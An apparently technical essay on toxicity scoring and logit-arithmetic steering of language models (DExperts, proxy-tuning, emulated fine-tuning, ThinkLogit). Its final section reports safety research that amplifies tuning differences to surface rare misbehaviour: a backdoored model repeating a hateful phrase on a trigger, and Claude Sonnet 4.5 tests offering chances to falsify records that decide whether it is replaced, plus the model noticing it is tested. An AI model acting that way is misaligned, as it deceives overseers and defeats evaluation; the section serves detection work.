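Accurate sampling doesn't help if the score that defines the target is wrong. In detoxification research, that score usually came from Perspective API, a free online service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The published average maximum toxicity scores for GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts all came from this classifier, which researchers had also used to choose the prompts.

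### What a score of 0.5 means

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive others out of the conversation. In 2020 the model behind the service was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its score expresses confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more toxic.

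The score isn't the probability that a text from an ordinary collection is toxic, either. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that only 2% of the texts in a real collection are toxic, and that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's collection. By Bayes' rule, a score s then corresponds to odds of

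s/(1 − s) × 0.02/0.98

A score of 0.9 means a probability of about 16%, and a score of 0.5 means 2%.

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts by taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity score range. Half of the sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% of the documents in the web collection they came from. They split each sentence in two and separately scored the first half, which served as the prompt. Only about 22,000 prompts counted as toxic, so at least 27,000 toxic sentences had openings that counted as non-toxic. These openings make up more than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts, which probably helps explain why GPT-2 produced toxic text from about half of the non-toxic prompts. The prompts are a demanding test, but the results are weak evidence of how often a model produces toxic output from ordinary text.

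Taking the worst of 25 scores also picks out the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in 200, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.995²⁵, or about 0.12, and DExperts scored between 0.118 and 0.128. Nobody measured the classifier's error rate on DExperts' output, but one in 200 is quite possible. Three of the dataset's creators rated 100 texts by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for texts written by people. Welbl and colleagues add that stopping after 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which may trigger the classifier.

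### When the same classifier chooses the training data

In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the DAPT model on the 2% of web documents that Perspective API scored as least toxic, then used the same API to score the model's output. This evaluation cannot reveal mistakes that the classifier also made when selecting the documents. For example, if it wrongly treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the selected documents will contain the word less often, the model will write it less often, and the model's toxicity score will fall even if its text is no less abusive.

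Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter training data for language models in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Hartmann and colleagues also list DExperts among the methods trained on labels from Perspective API, but this is a mistake, because Liu and colleagues used comments labelled by people.

DExperts is less directly connected to the classifier. Its training comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, and labels for toxicity datasets usually follow the annotation scheme behind Perspective API's own training data. The anti-expert and the classifier may have learned some of the same human errors, which could make DExperts look better than it is. But this is unlikely to explain its lead over DAPT, because the classifier directly selected DAPT's training data.

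### How far people agreed with the scores

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared Perspective scores with human ratings. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter base model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested three ways to reduce its toxicity. The first removed training documents whose Perspective score exceeded a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents. The second generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier labelled safe, or the least toxic if none was. The third was PPLM. They did not test GeDi, DExperts or any other method that combines the logits of several models.

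| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. The sample contained extra texts with high toxicity scores, and Welbl and colleagues weighted the ratings to correct for this. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic. Agreement among the raters was fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

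The automatic scores were much less reliable above 0.75, where people considered far fewer continuations toxic than the scores implied. This gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective API rated as probably toxic were false positives. When the model with the strictest training filter produced continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay".

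When detoxification works, the share of flagged text that is a false alarm should rise. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of a model's continuations, of which 40 are toxic and 10 are harmless. If a method removes 36 of the toxic ones and none of the harmless ones, 10 of the remaining 14 are false alarms. After that, the method can improve its score mostly by avoiding harmless text that the classifier misjudges. Differences between very low scores, such as the toxicity probabilities of 0.016 for TRACE and 0.015 for LTLA, are therefore almost no evidence of which text people would find less offensive.

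### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted existing text, using the loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The strictest filter raised the loss to about the level of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the filtered model's size. The loss rose by 34% on documents that Perspective API scored as toxic, as intended, but also by 7% on documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

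Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in English closer to that of white Americans. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African-American English tweets, at 5.53 compared with 4.77.

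When prompted with tweets in African-American English, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for other tweets. Filtering lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects. The average share of toxic ratings was 0.11 for African-American English and 0.10 for the other tweets before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. So the gap in the automatic scores probably came largely from the classifier.

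A small change in loss does not show that a method is harmless. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of texts, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−(ln ε)/n

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, this is only 0.046. A filter that rejected 99% of the texts about women would hardly change the average loss, even though the system would almost never write about women.

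*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested one logit method, GeDi, alongside DAPT, PPLM and an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten continuations, with GPT-2 Medium as the base model. It did not test DExperts. It compared non-toxic tweets in African-American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, to vary the dialect while keeping the content roughly the same. It also used 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

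Every method that could be tested this way raised perplexity on ordinary non-toxic tweets, and more so on tweets in the dialect and tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Part of the general increase probably arose because the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets, but that mismatch alone does not explain why perplexity rose so much more on some tweets than on others.

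GeDi's usual exponent, ω = 30, gave almost infinite perplexity, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for the main comparison. Existing text contains many tokens that the guide scores slightly lower than the alternatives, and a large exponent turns each small difference into a large penalty. For example, if the guide gives one token an attribute probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, an exponent of 30 reduces the second token's odds relative to the first by a factor of about 800. When Xu and colleagues increased ω, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about 3 to nearly 400.

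These figures measure how well the model predicts existing text, but a writing tool may never need to produce those exact words. Xu and colleagues therefore also had people compare detoxified continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with unsteered GPT-2's. People found the text from every detoxification method less toxic. However, more than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT lost fluency. The results were consistently worse for African-American English. People preferred GeDi to GPT-2 on relevance only half as often for prompts in that dialect as for the others. In one example, GeDi continued a tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

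Xu and colleagues attributed the bias to spurious correlations in the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so harmless words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic text. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and the words along with the abuse.

Subtracting one model from another cancels only what the two models share, so this problem remains. Suppose a word for a minority group makes up 6 of every 10,000 words in toxic comments and 1 of every 10,000 in non-toxic ones. An expert and an anti-expert that learned only these frequencies would give the word a probability ratio of 1/6. At α = 2, DExperts would divide its odds relative to a neutral word by 36. Real guides use context, so the penalty would vary from sentence to sentence.

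DExperts is probably vulnerable to this bias, since Liu and colleagues trained its guides on the same collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used for their GeDi guide. Liu's team may have made the bias worse by excluding from the expert's data every comment that any labeller had called toxic, so one person's misreading was enough to remove a harmless comment in African-American English. This is an inference from the training data, because neither Welbl's nor Xu's study measured the effect for DExperts.

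### The classifier changed without notice

Jigsaw kept retraining the model behind Perspective API, partly to correct such biases, and did not announce every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts had 21,744 toxic prompts when scored in 2020 and 11,676 when rescored in February 2023. The paper reports this as a 49% fall, though its counts give 46%. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the highest quarter of the score range, but after rescoring that quarter held 5,228.

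Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 in 2020 but 0.11 under the newer version, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The rescoring also moved 232 prompts from non-toxic to toxic, and the largest increases were mostly for swearing or slurs that the old version had missed. The newer scores were probably more accurate, but researchers could no longer compare them with the old ones.

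The changes also altered rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the output of 37 language models at different times since its launch in November 2022. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023. The proportion of toxic text changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, though its proportion of toxic text fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, so many models must have had very similar scores.

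UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, had a published average maximum toxicity of 0.332. Rescoring the same text gave 0.236. Scores fell by different proportions for different methods, so no single factor can convert old scores to new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, and treating published scores as outdated when the texts are unavailable.

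### A 2026 table that mixes two versions

The February 2026 version of the table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, which puts scores from 2021 beside a newer GPT-2 baseline, also includes DExperts. They had printed the same rows in 2025. They say they copied the figures for DExperts, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi from Liu and colleagues, but they do not list GPT-2 among them.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, rescored the released texts from GeDi, PPLM and DAPT and reran DExperts on the same 10,000 prompts. They scored all four with a single later version of the API, so their results can be used to check the rows. The table gives average maximum toxicity.

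| Method | Published in 2021 | 2026 table | Single later version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.385 | 0.39 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.38 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.27 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.21 |

The GPT-2 row of the 2026 table matches the later version of the API, while the other rows match the 2021 paper exactly. GPT-2's toxicity probability fits the same pattern, at 0.254 in the 2026 table and 0.25 in *Goodtriever*, compared with 0.520 in the 2021 paper. The rows therefore almost certainly come from different versions of the API, although neither paper gives the date of its GPT-2 scores.

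Mixing scores from the two versions of the classifier makes the older methods look much worse than they were. DAPT and PPLM appear to make GPT-2 more toxic, and DExperts appears to reduce average maximum toxicity by 18%, compared with 40% in the original experiment and 46% on the later version. The five methods rank in the same order in 2021 and 2023, so DExperts still led the other four after the classifier changed.

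The comparison with LTLA, the paper's own method, changes more. In the 2026 table, the toxicity probability is 0.015 for LTLA and 0.128 for DExperts. On the later version, DExperts scored 0.02, so the difference almost disappears. LTLA still has a lower average maximum toxicity, 0.152 against 0.21, but its token weights were fitted to Perspective API scores, which may explain some of that difference. A fair test would score new output from both methods on the same day.

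### The closure of Perspective API

Researchers have little time left to run such a test with the original classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody will then be able to reproduce results based on the API, because the scores can't be recovered or verified.

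They have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive provides a fixed reference for those texts, but it cannot be used to score the output of a new method. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or openly released classifiers with fixed versions.

Changing the classifier can also bring back the circularity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, including the collection Liu and colleagues used to train DExperts. If researchers scored DExperts with Detoxify, the guides and the scorer would have been trained on the same labels.

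Liu and colleagues released their generated continuations, so researchers will still be able to score them with another classifier, or ask people to rate them, after the API is gone. This would not reproduce the original score of 0.314, but it could test whether DExperts still scores better than GeDi and DAPT.

The human comparisons from 2021 do not depend on the API either, and also favoured DExperts. They support the claim that DExperts made text less toxic, but cannot confirm the size of the reduction. Liu and colleagues collected 240 comparisons for each pair of methods, so the 10-point margin over GPT-2 is about 24 comparisons. The prompts came from general web text, and Liu and colleagues did not report separate results for African-American English or for prompts that mention minorities, where Xu and colleagues had found that other methods did the most damage.

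## Carrying the effect of tuning from a small model to a large one

Small GPT-2 guides had steered GPT-2 Large and GPT-3, although the guides wrote worse text than the models they steered. Small models might therefore be able to transfer more than a tone or a lower rate of abuse. Tuning a base model into an assistant is expensive for the largest models, and outsiders cannot do it when the weights are private. If tuning shifts the logits of small and large models in roughly the same way, it would be enough to tune a small model and add the resulting shift to the logits of a large, untuned one.

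### The case where the formula is exact

For this purpose the expert is a small model after tuning, and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning. Let z_L be the logits of the large base model, z_S those of the small base model and z_S⁺ those of the small tuned model. The combined logits are

z_L + α(z_S⁺ − z_S)

If the "large" model is in fact the small base model and α = 1, then z_S cancels and only z_S⁺ remains. The formula returns the tuned model exactly, whatever the tuning was. This is a useful check on the algebra, but it is no evidence that the method works. The claim becomes empirical only when the sizes differ. It is then that

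log P_L⁺ − log P_L ≈ log P_S⁺ − log P_S

apart from a constant, where P_L⁺ is the large model as it would be after the same tuning.

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the reward problem with a KL penalty. Any tuned model P⁺ is the exact solution of that problem if the reward for a text is log(P⁺/P) and the penalty weight is 1, because P · exp(log(P⁺/P)) = P⁺. Mitchell and colleagues take this reward from the small pair of models and apply it to a larger base model. When the sizes are equal, the sum that normalises each token's probabilities is always 1, so local and global normalisation agree. Otherwise, the sum varies from token to token, and sampling one token at a time only approximates the target.

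Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table uses invented probabilities for three possible answers.

| Next word | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned ÷ small base | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.88 |
| Beijing | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.10 |

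The small tuned model answers with a place but gives Paris and Beijing equal probability. The large base model favours Paris, the correct answer, over Beijing by nine to one, but is more likely to give the year than either city. The combined model answers with a place and keeps the nine-to-one preference for Paris.

The same sum can also be written as z_S⁺ + (z_L − z_S), which starts from the small tuned model and adds the difference between the large and small base models, similar to the difference used in contrastive decoding. A fair test therefore compares the combination with both the large base model, to check that the tuning had an effect, and the small tuned model, to check that the large model contributed something.

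### Pretraining at one scale and tuning at another

Mitchell and colleagues call the method emulated fine-tuning and used it to study which abilities grow with the size of the pretrained model and which with the size of the model being tuned. In "up-scaling", they added a small model's tuning shift to a large base model, and in "down-scaling", they added a large model's shift to a small one. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

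Averaged over all the models and prompts, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. It improved helpfulness less, whereas down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. The small tuned model did not have the facts that up-scaling added, so they must have come from the large base model, which is good evidence of re-ranking.

The 70% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. No tuned version of the largest first-generation Llama, which has 65 billion parameters, was available, so a tuned 33-billion-parameter model set the upper end of the scale for that base model. This made the gap between the base model and the upper end easier to close. The fact-checking was also noisy. GPT-4 and paid annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error in 61 of 100 cases, when chance would give about 50. Mitchell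 and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Extreme ratios did much less damage here than in contrastive decoding. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the large model's adjustment for tokens outside the small tuned model's nucleus. They describe this filter as mildly helpful, but it reduced errors per answer only with p = 0.95, from 0.300 to 0.289. Errors rose to about 0.35 with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8.

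A user can also mix several shifts. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their shifts in different proportions. The balance between the two qualities changed smoothly without retraining. Adding the same mixtures to the 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off between them across the range of proportions.

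### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closed

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same formula on standard benchmarks, with α = 1. Alisa Liu was also the first author of *DExperts* (2021), and Liu's *Decoding-time experts for language model adaptation* (2024) describes proxy-tuning as an application of that paper's idea.

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. One test, AlpacaFarm, has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. In ToxiGen, the prompt is a list of hateful statements, which the model should not continue. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a common misconception. Other experiments used a small expert trained on Python code or tuned on the training examples for a single task.

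The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how much of the gap to the tuned 70B model proxy-tuning closed, measured from the untuned 70B model and from the tuned 7B model.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned | Gap closed from 70B untuned | Gap closed from 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
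| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 | 70 |
| GSM8K, chat expert | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 | 31 |
| ToxiGen, toxic output | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | – |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 | – |
| CodexEval, code expert | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32 | 9 |
| DS-1000, code expert | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28 | below 7B |
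| TriviaQA, task expert | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98 | 95 |
| GSM8K, task expert | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76 | 49 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average over the first five tests. This number makes the method look more effective than it is, because the small chat model alone would close about 76% of the same gap. Most of the gap exists because an untuned model, given a bare question, often does not try to answer it. The untuned 70B model solved only 9.6% of the GSM8K problems, whereas O'Brien and Lewis got 51.0% from a slightly smaller model of the previous generation by putting eight worked examples in the prompt.

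The last column better shows how much the large model contributed, which varied widely and was greatest on TriviaQA. The 7B expert had learned from 88,000 trivia questions to give short answers in the expected form, but it could not supply facts it had never learned. The combination answered nearly as many questions as a 70B model tuned directly on the same data, so most of the additional facts must already have been in the large base model.

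The combination failed most clearly at programming. With the general 70B model, it did worse than the 7B code model alone on DS-1000, a set of Python problems from Stack Overflow, and only slightly better on CodexEval, where the model completes short functions. With the 13B model, it did worse than the 7B code model on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale does not help a model that has already specialised. The small model had been trained further on a large body of code, which probably taught it things that the general 70B model lacked. The tuned 70B code model had also learned from code, and adding the small model's shift to a general model could not reproduce those gains.

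On TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model's written answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, though they were slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may damage some knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves. On the multiple-choice version, however, the chat model scored 9 points higher. Raising α made the proxy-tuned model's answers more truthful throughout, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering makes the model decline more questions.

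The prompts also complicate the TruthfulQA comparison with untuned models. The chat expert received a system message with instructions to be honest and to explain when a question made no sense. The two untuned models received no such message, so the shift includes the effects of both the message and tuning.

### Which words the small model changed

Liu and colleagues compared the steered 13B model with its untuned version token by token, given the same preceding text. Steering changed the most likely token in 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm and 24.6% on ToxiGen, so at least three-quarters of the tokens were already the base model's top prediction. In the arithmetic solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one answer is correct. On TruthfulQA,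 the words whose probability rose most included "While", "common" (as in "is a common myth") and "provide" (as in "I cannot provide").

This pattern fits the idea that tuning mostly affects how an answer is organised, while the large model supplies most of the content. Changes were most frequent at the beginning of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens was not enough, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

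The small model also contributed some output that the large one would hardly ever have produced alone. For example, the GSM8K training solutions put the final answer after four hash signs. The proxy-tuned models did the same more than 99.7% of the time, although nothing in the prompt mentioned this format.

In one experiment, the small model probably supplied facts too. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 onwards. They trained the 7B Llama 2 on ten articles retrieved for each question, which raised its own accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the resulting shift in its scores to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain was only about a quarter of the small model's, even though the articles had been chosen to match the questions.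 GPT-3.5 may have learned some of this news from more recent instruction-tuning data, which could help explain its accuracy without the shift.

### Long reasoning

From 2024, developers trained "reasoning models" to write long solutions in which they check their work and correct mistakes, which is a larger change than a new tone or format. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a small reasoning model could produce this behavior in a large base model. Their method, ThinkLogit, steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been tuned on 800,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

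The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts. The first four tests are competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of PhD-level science questions.

| Test | 1.5B reasoning model | 32B base | ThinkLogit | 32B trained on long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
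| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| Average | 32.5 | 32.3 | 40.2 | 57.2 |

ThinkLogit beat both of its components on average, but closed only about a third of the gap to a 32B model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model further on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, some written by the small model and some by the large one. This raised the average score to 41.7. They say this version closes 77% of the gap to s1.1-32B, another fully tuned model, but they calculated that figure using an average of 44.5 for s1.1-32B. The five published scores for s1.1-32B average 50.5, which means the new version closes about 52% of the gap.

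Some of the gain comes from re-ranking the large model's candidate tokens, and some from ability the small model supplies. On GPQA, the small model was much weaker than the large one, so the gain probably came from getting the large model to use its own knowledge of science more carefully. On AIME 2025, the combination hardly improved on the small model alone, so the small model could account for nearly all of the gain over the base model.

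On AIME 2025, four attempts by the steered model were more likely to include a correct answer than 16 attempts by the base model. The steered model therefore did more than pick the best of the answers the base model usually gives. It may still have reached the new answers through steps that were plausible under the base model, since many small shifts can add up to a text the base model would almost never produce.

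Two simpler methods, replacing the end of the answer with "Wait" and putting a single long solution in the prompt, also lengthened the base model's reasoning, but they produced smaller gains than ThinkLogit or none. Extra length alone therefore does not explain ThinkLogit's results.

ThinkLogit leaves the first 100 tokens unsteered. Steering from the first token led to repetition and the lowest accuracy in the test, while waiting for more than 200 tokens let the model produce its usual short solutions. Proxy-tuning did not have this problem with early steering, perhaps because the opening of a chat model's response is closer to text that a base model can continue.

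Zhang and colleagues also carried over the effect of reinforcement learning from small models to large ones. The gains on AIME were 1.7 to 2.9 points. With 30 problems and eight attempts each, that is 4 to 7 more correct answers out of 240, so these results are much weaker evidence than the main ones.

### Suppressing what a model has memorised

The shift can also be used to suppress knowledge. An analyst who tests a trading strategy on data from 2015 does not want a model that has learned what happened in 2016. Training a large model from scratch on older text would solve this but is rarely affordable. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) instead tuned one small model on text to be forgotten and another on text to be retained. They subtracted the "forget" model's logits from the "retain" model's and added the difference to the large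 model's logits, a method they called divergence decoding. A second version bans the k tokens that the "forget" model favours most over the "retain" model.

On a standard benchmark for removing news articles from a model, the method matched or beat earlier methods at suppressing both the articles' exact wording and their content. It worked even when the small pair were trigram models. A trigram model had worked poorly as the amateur model in contrastive decoding, but here it only has to recognise strings from a known collection.

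Merchant and Levy then asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B to suggest takeover targets. With a pair of 4-billion-parameter models tuned on selected past deals, it named far fewer of the targets it had memorised and lost almost no accuracy on a general knowledge test. In another experiment, the method reduced the model's tendency to choose airline shares based on outdated performance.

This is purely re-ranking. The small models only indicate what to avoid, and the large model supplies the alternative. The large model's weights still hold the deals, so knowledge of a deal may still influence a forecast about a company even when the output is steered away from the company's name. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method can block recall than that it allows a clean test of a trading strategy.

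The small models must also predict the same format as the large one. If the large model is about to write a company name after "1." and a small model predicts a bullet or a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models' logits at that point may be noise.

### Running costs and matching vocabularies

A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so adding two small models of n parameters each to a large model of N parameters raises the computation per token from about 2N to 2(N + 2n) operations. For Llama 2, two 7B models add 20% to the computation of the 70B model but more than double that of the 13B model. Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, about 1.5 times for the 70B model and 2.4 times for the 13B model, because they ran the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran the models on separate processors was about as fast as a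 directly tuned model. ThinkLogit, which uses much smaller guide models, generated about 25% fewer tokens per second than the 32B model alone.

Mitchell and colleagues reduced the time in another way, by having the small tuned model write a block of tokens that the two base models then check in one pass. The program keeps the tokens up to the first one that the combined model would have chosen differently. On the chatbot prompts, blocks of eight raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second without changing the output. Decoding is faster because the small tuned model and the combined model agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, they differed strongly at only two points, one of which was the number of calories.

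The extra computation per token also means that tuning the large model can eventually take less computation overall. Merchant and Levy calculated the break-even point between divergence decoding and the simplest method of retraining a model to forget. If N is 27 billion, n is 4 billion, and the texts to forget and retain have a million tokens each, read once, divergence decoding uses less computation until the model has generated about 7 million tokens. This assumes that both methods work equally well.

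The models may come from different families, but as in DExperts they must normally share a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by pairing each token in one vocabulary with the most similarly spelled token in the other. With this mapping, the small Qwen model raised the score of the already instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the 40 AMC problems from 53.8% to 55.8%, and to 59.3% after the additional training on pairs.

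The method is also harder to apply to private models, because a service may return few logits or none. With GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues could get only the five highest log-probabilities and could not make the model continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only one token.

### Turning the difference into training data

One way to avoid both the running cost and the matching vocabularies is to use the difference once, to write training examples. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, did this with a tuned model and its own earlier, untuned version. At each step, their method CoDIT picks the token with the highest

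log P(after tuning) − log P(before tuning)

among those that pass a plausibility threshold under the tuned model. Knowledge that both versions share largely cancels, and the behaviour added by tuning stands out.

They generated answers to about 250,000 instructions with each of three tuned models, then trained three base models of 4 or 8 billion parameters on each set. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests judged by GPT-4o, all nine combinations improved, with an average score of 48.9 compared with 45.3 for training on the tuned models' ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, five of the nine improved. A separate model judged the two kinds of answers about equally good, so better writing probably does not explain the gain.

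The theory behind CoDIT is the first-order approximation that Lu and colleagues used for detoxification. It implies that CoDIT favours text that would push a model's weights in the direction of the original tuning. Ichinose and colleagues found that training on CoDIT's answers did move the weights in a direction closer to that of the original tuning than training on ordinary answers did.

CoDIT adds information by training the model, so its results do not show what re-ranking alone can do for a fixed base model. But they support emulated fine-tuning's assumption that the effect of tuning can be separated from much of the knowledge the model had before tuning.

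### Amplifying the difference to find rare behaviour

Tuning can have side effects that occur too rarely for ordinary tests to find. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applies the subtraction to this problem. The method samples from

z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

where the two sets of logits come from the same model after and before tuning. This is DExperts with only an anti-expert, and the anti-expert is the model's own past. At α = 0 it gives the tuned model, and at α = −1 the earlier one. Suppose that tuning raises the probability of some token from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. At α = 1, the formula multiplies it by about 100 again, to roughly 1 in 100.

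Goodfire's researchers tuned a small Llama chat model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With the effect of tuning amplified at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30 attempts, and most of the amplified answers were still coherent.

Amplification also revealed an effect of training before the training had finished. Another small model always refused a request to say something hurtful until a round of reinforcement learning, after which it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of that training was complete, the model never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25. This required α = 20, and the text stayed readable only because training had changed the model so little by then.

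In a third test, the team examined a model with a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 of 50 amplified ones. A better-hidden behaviour might leave no such trace in the logits.

Anthropic has used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, describes comparisons with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by falsifying records that would decide whether it was replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in most of these scenarios that it seemed to be in a test. Amplification made such statements more frequent and often earlier. It also made the model blunter, and the model sometimes began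 a correction with "Let me offer a reality check here".

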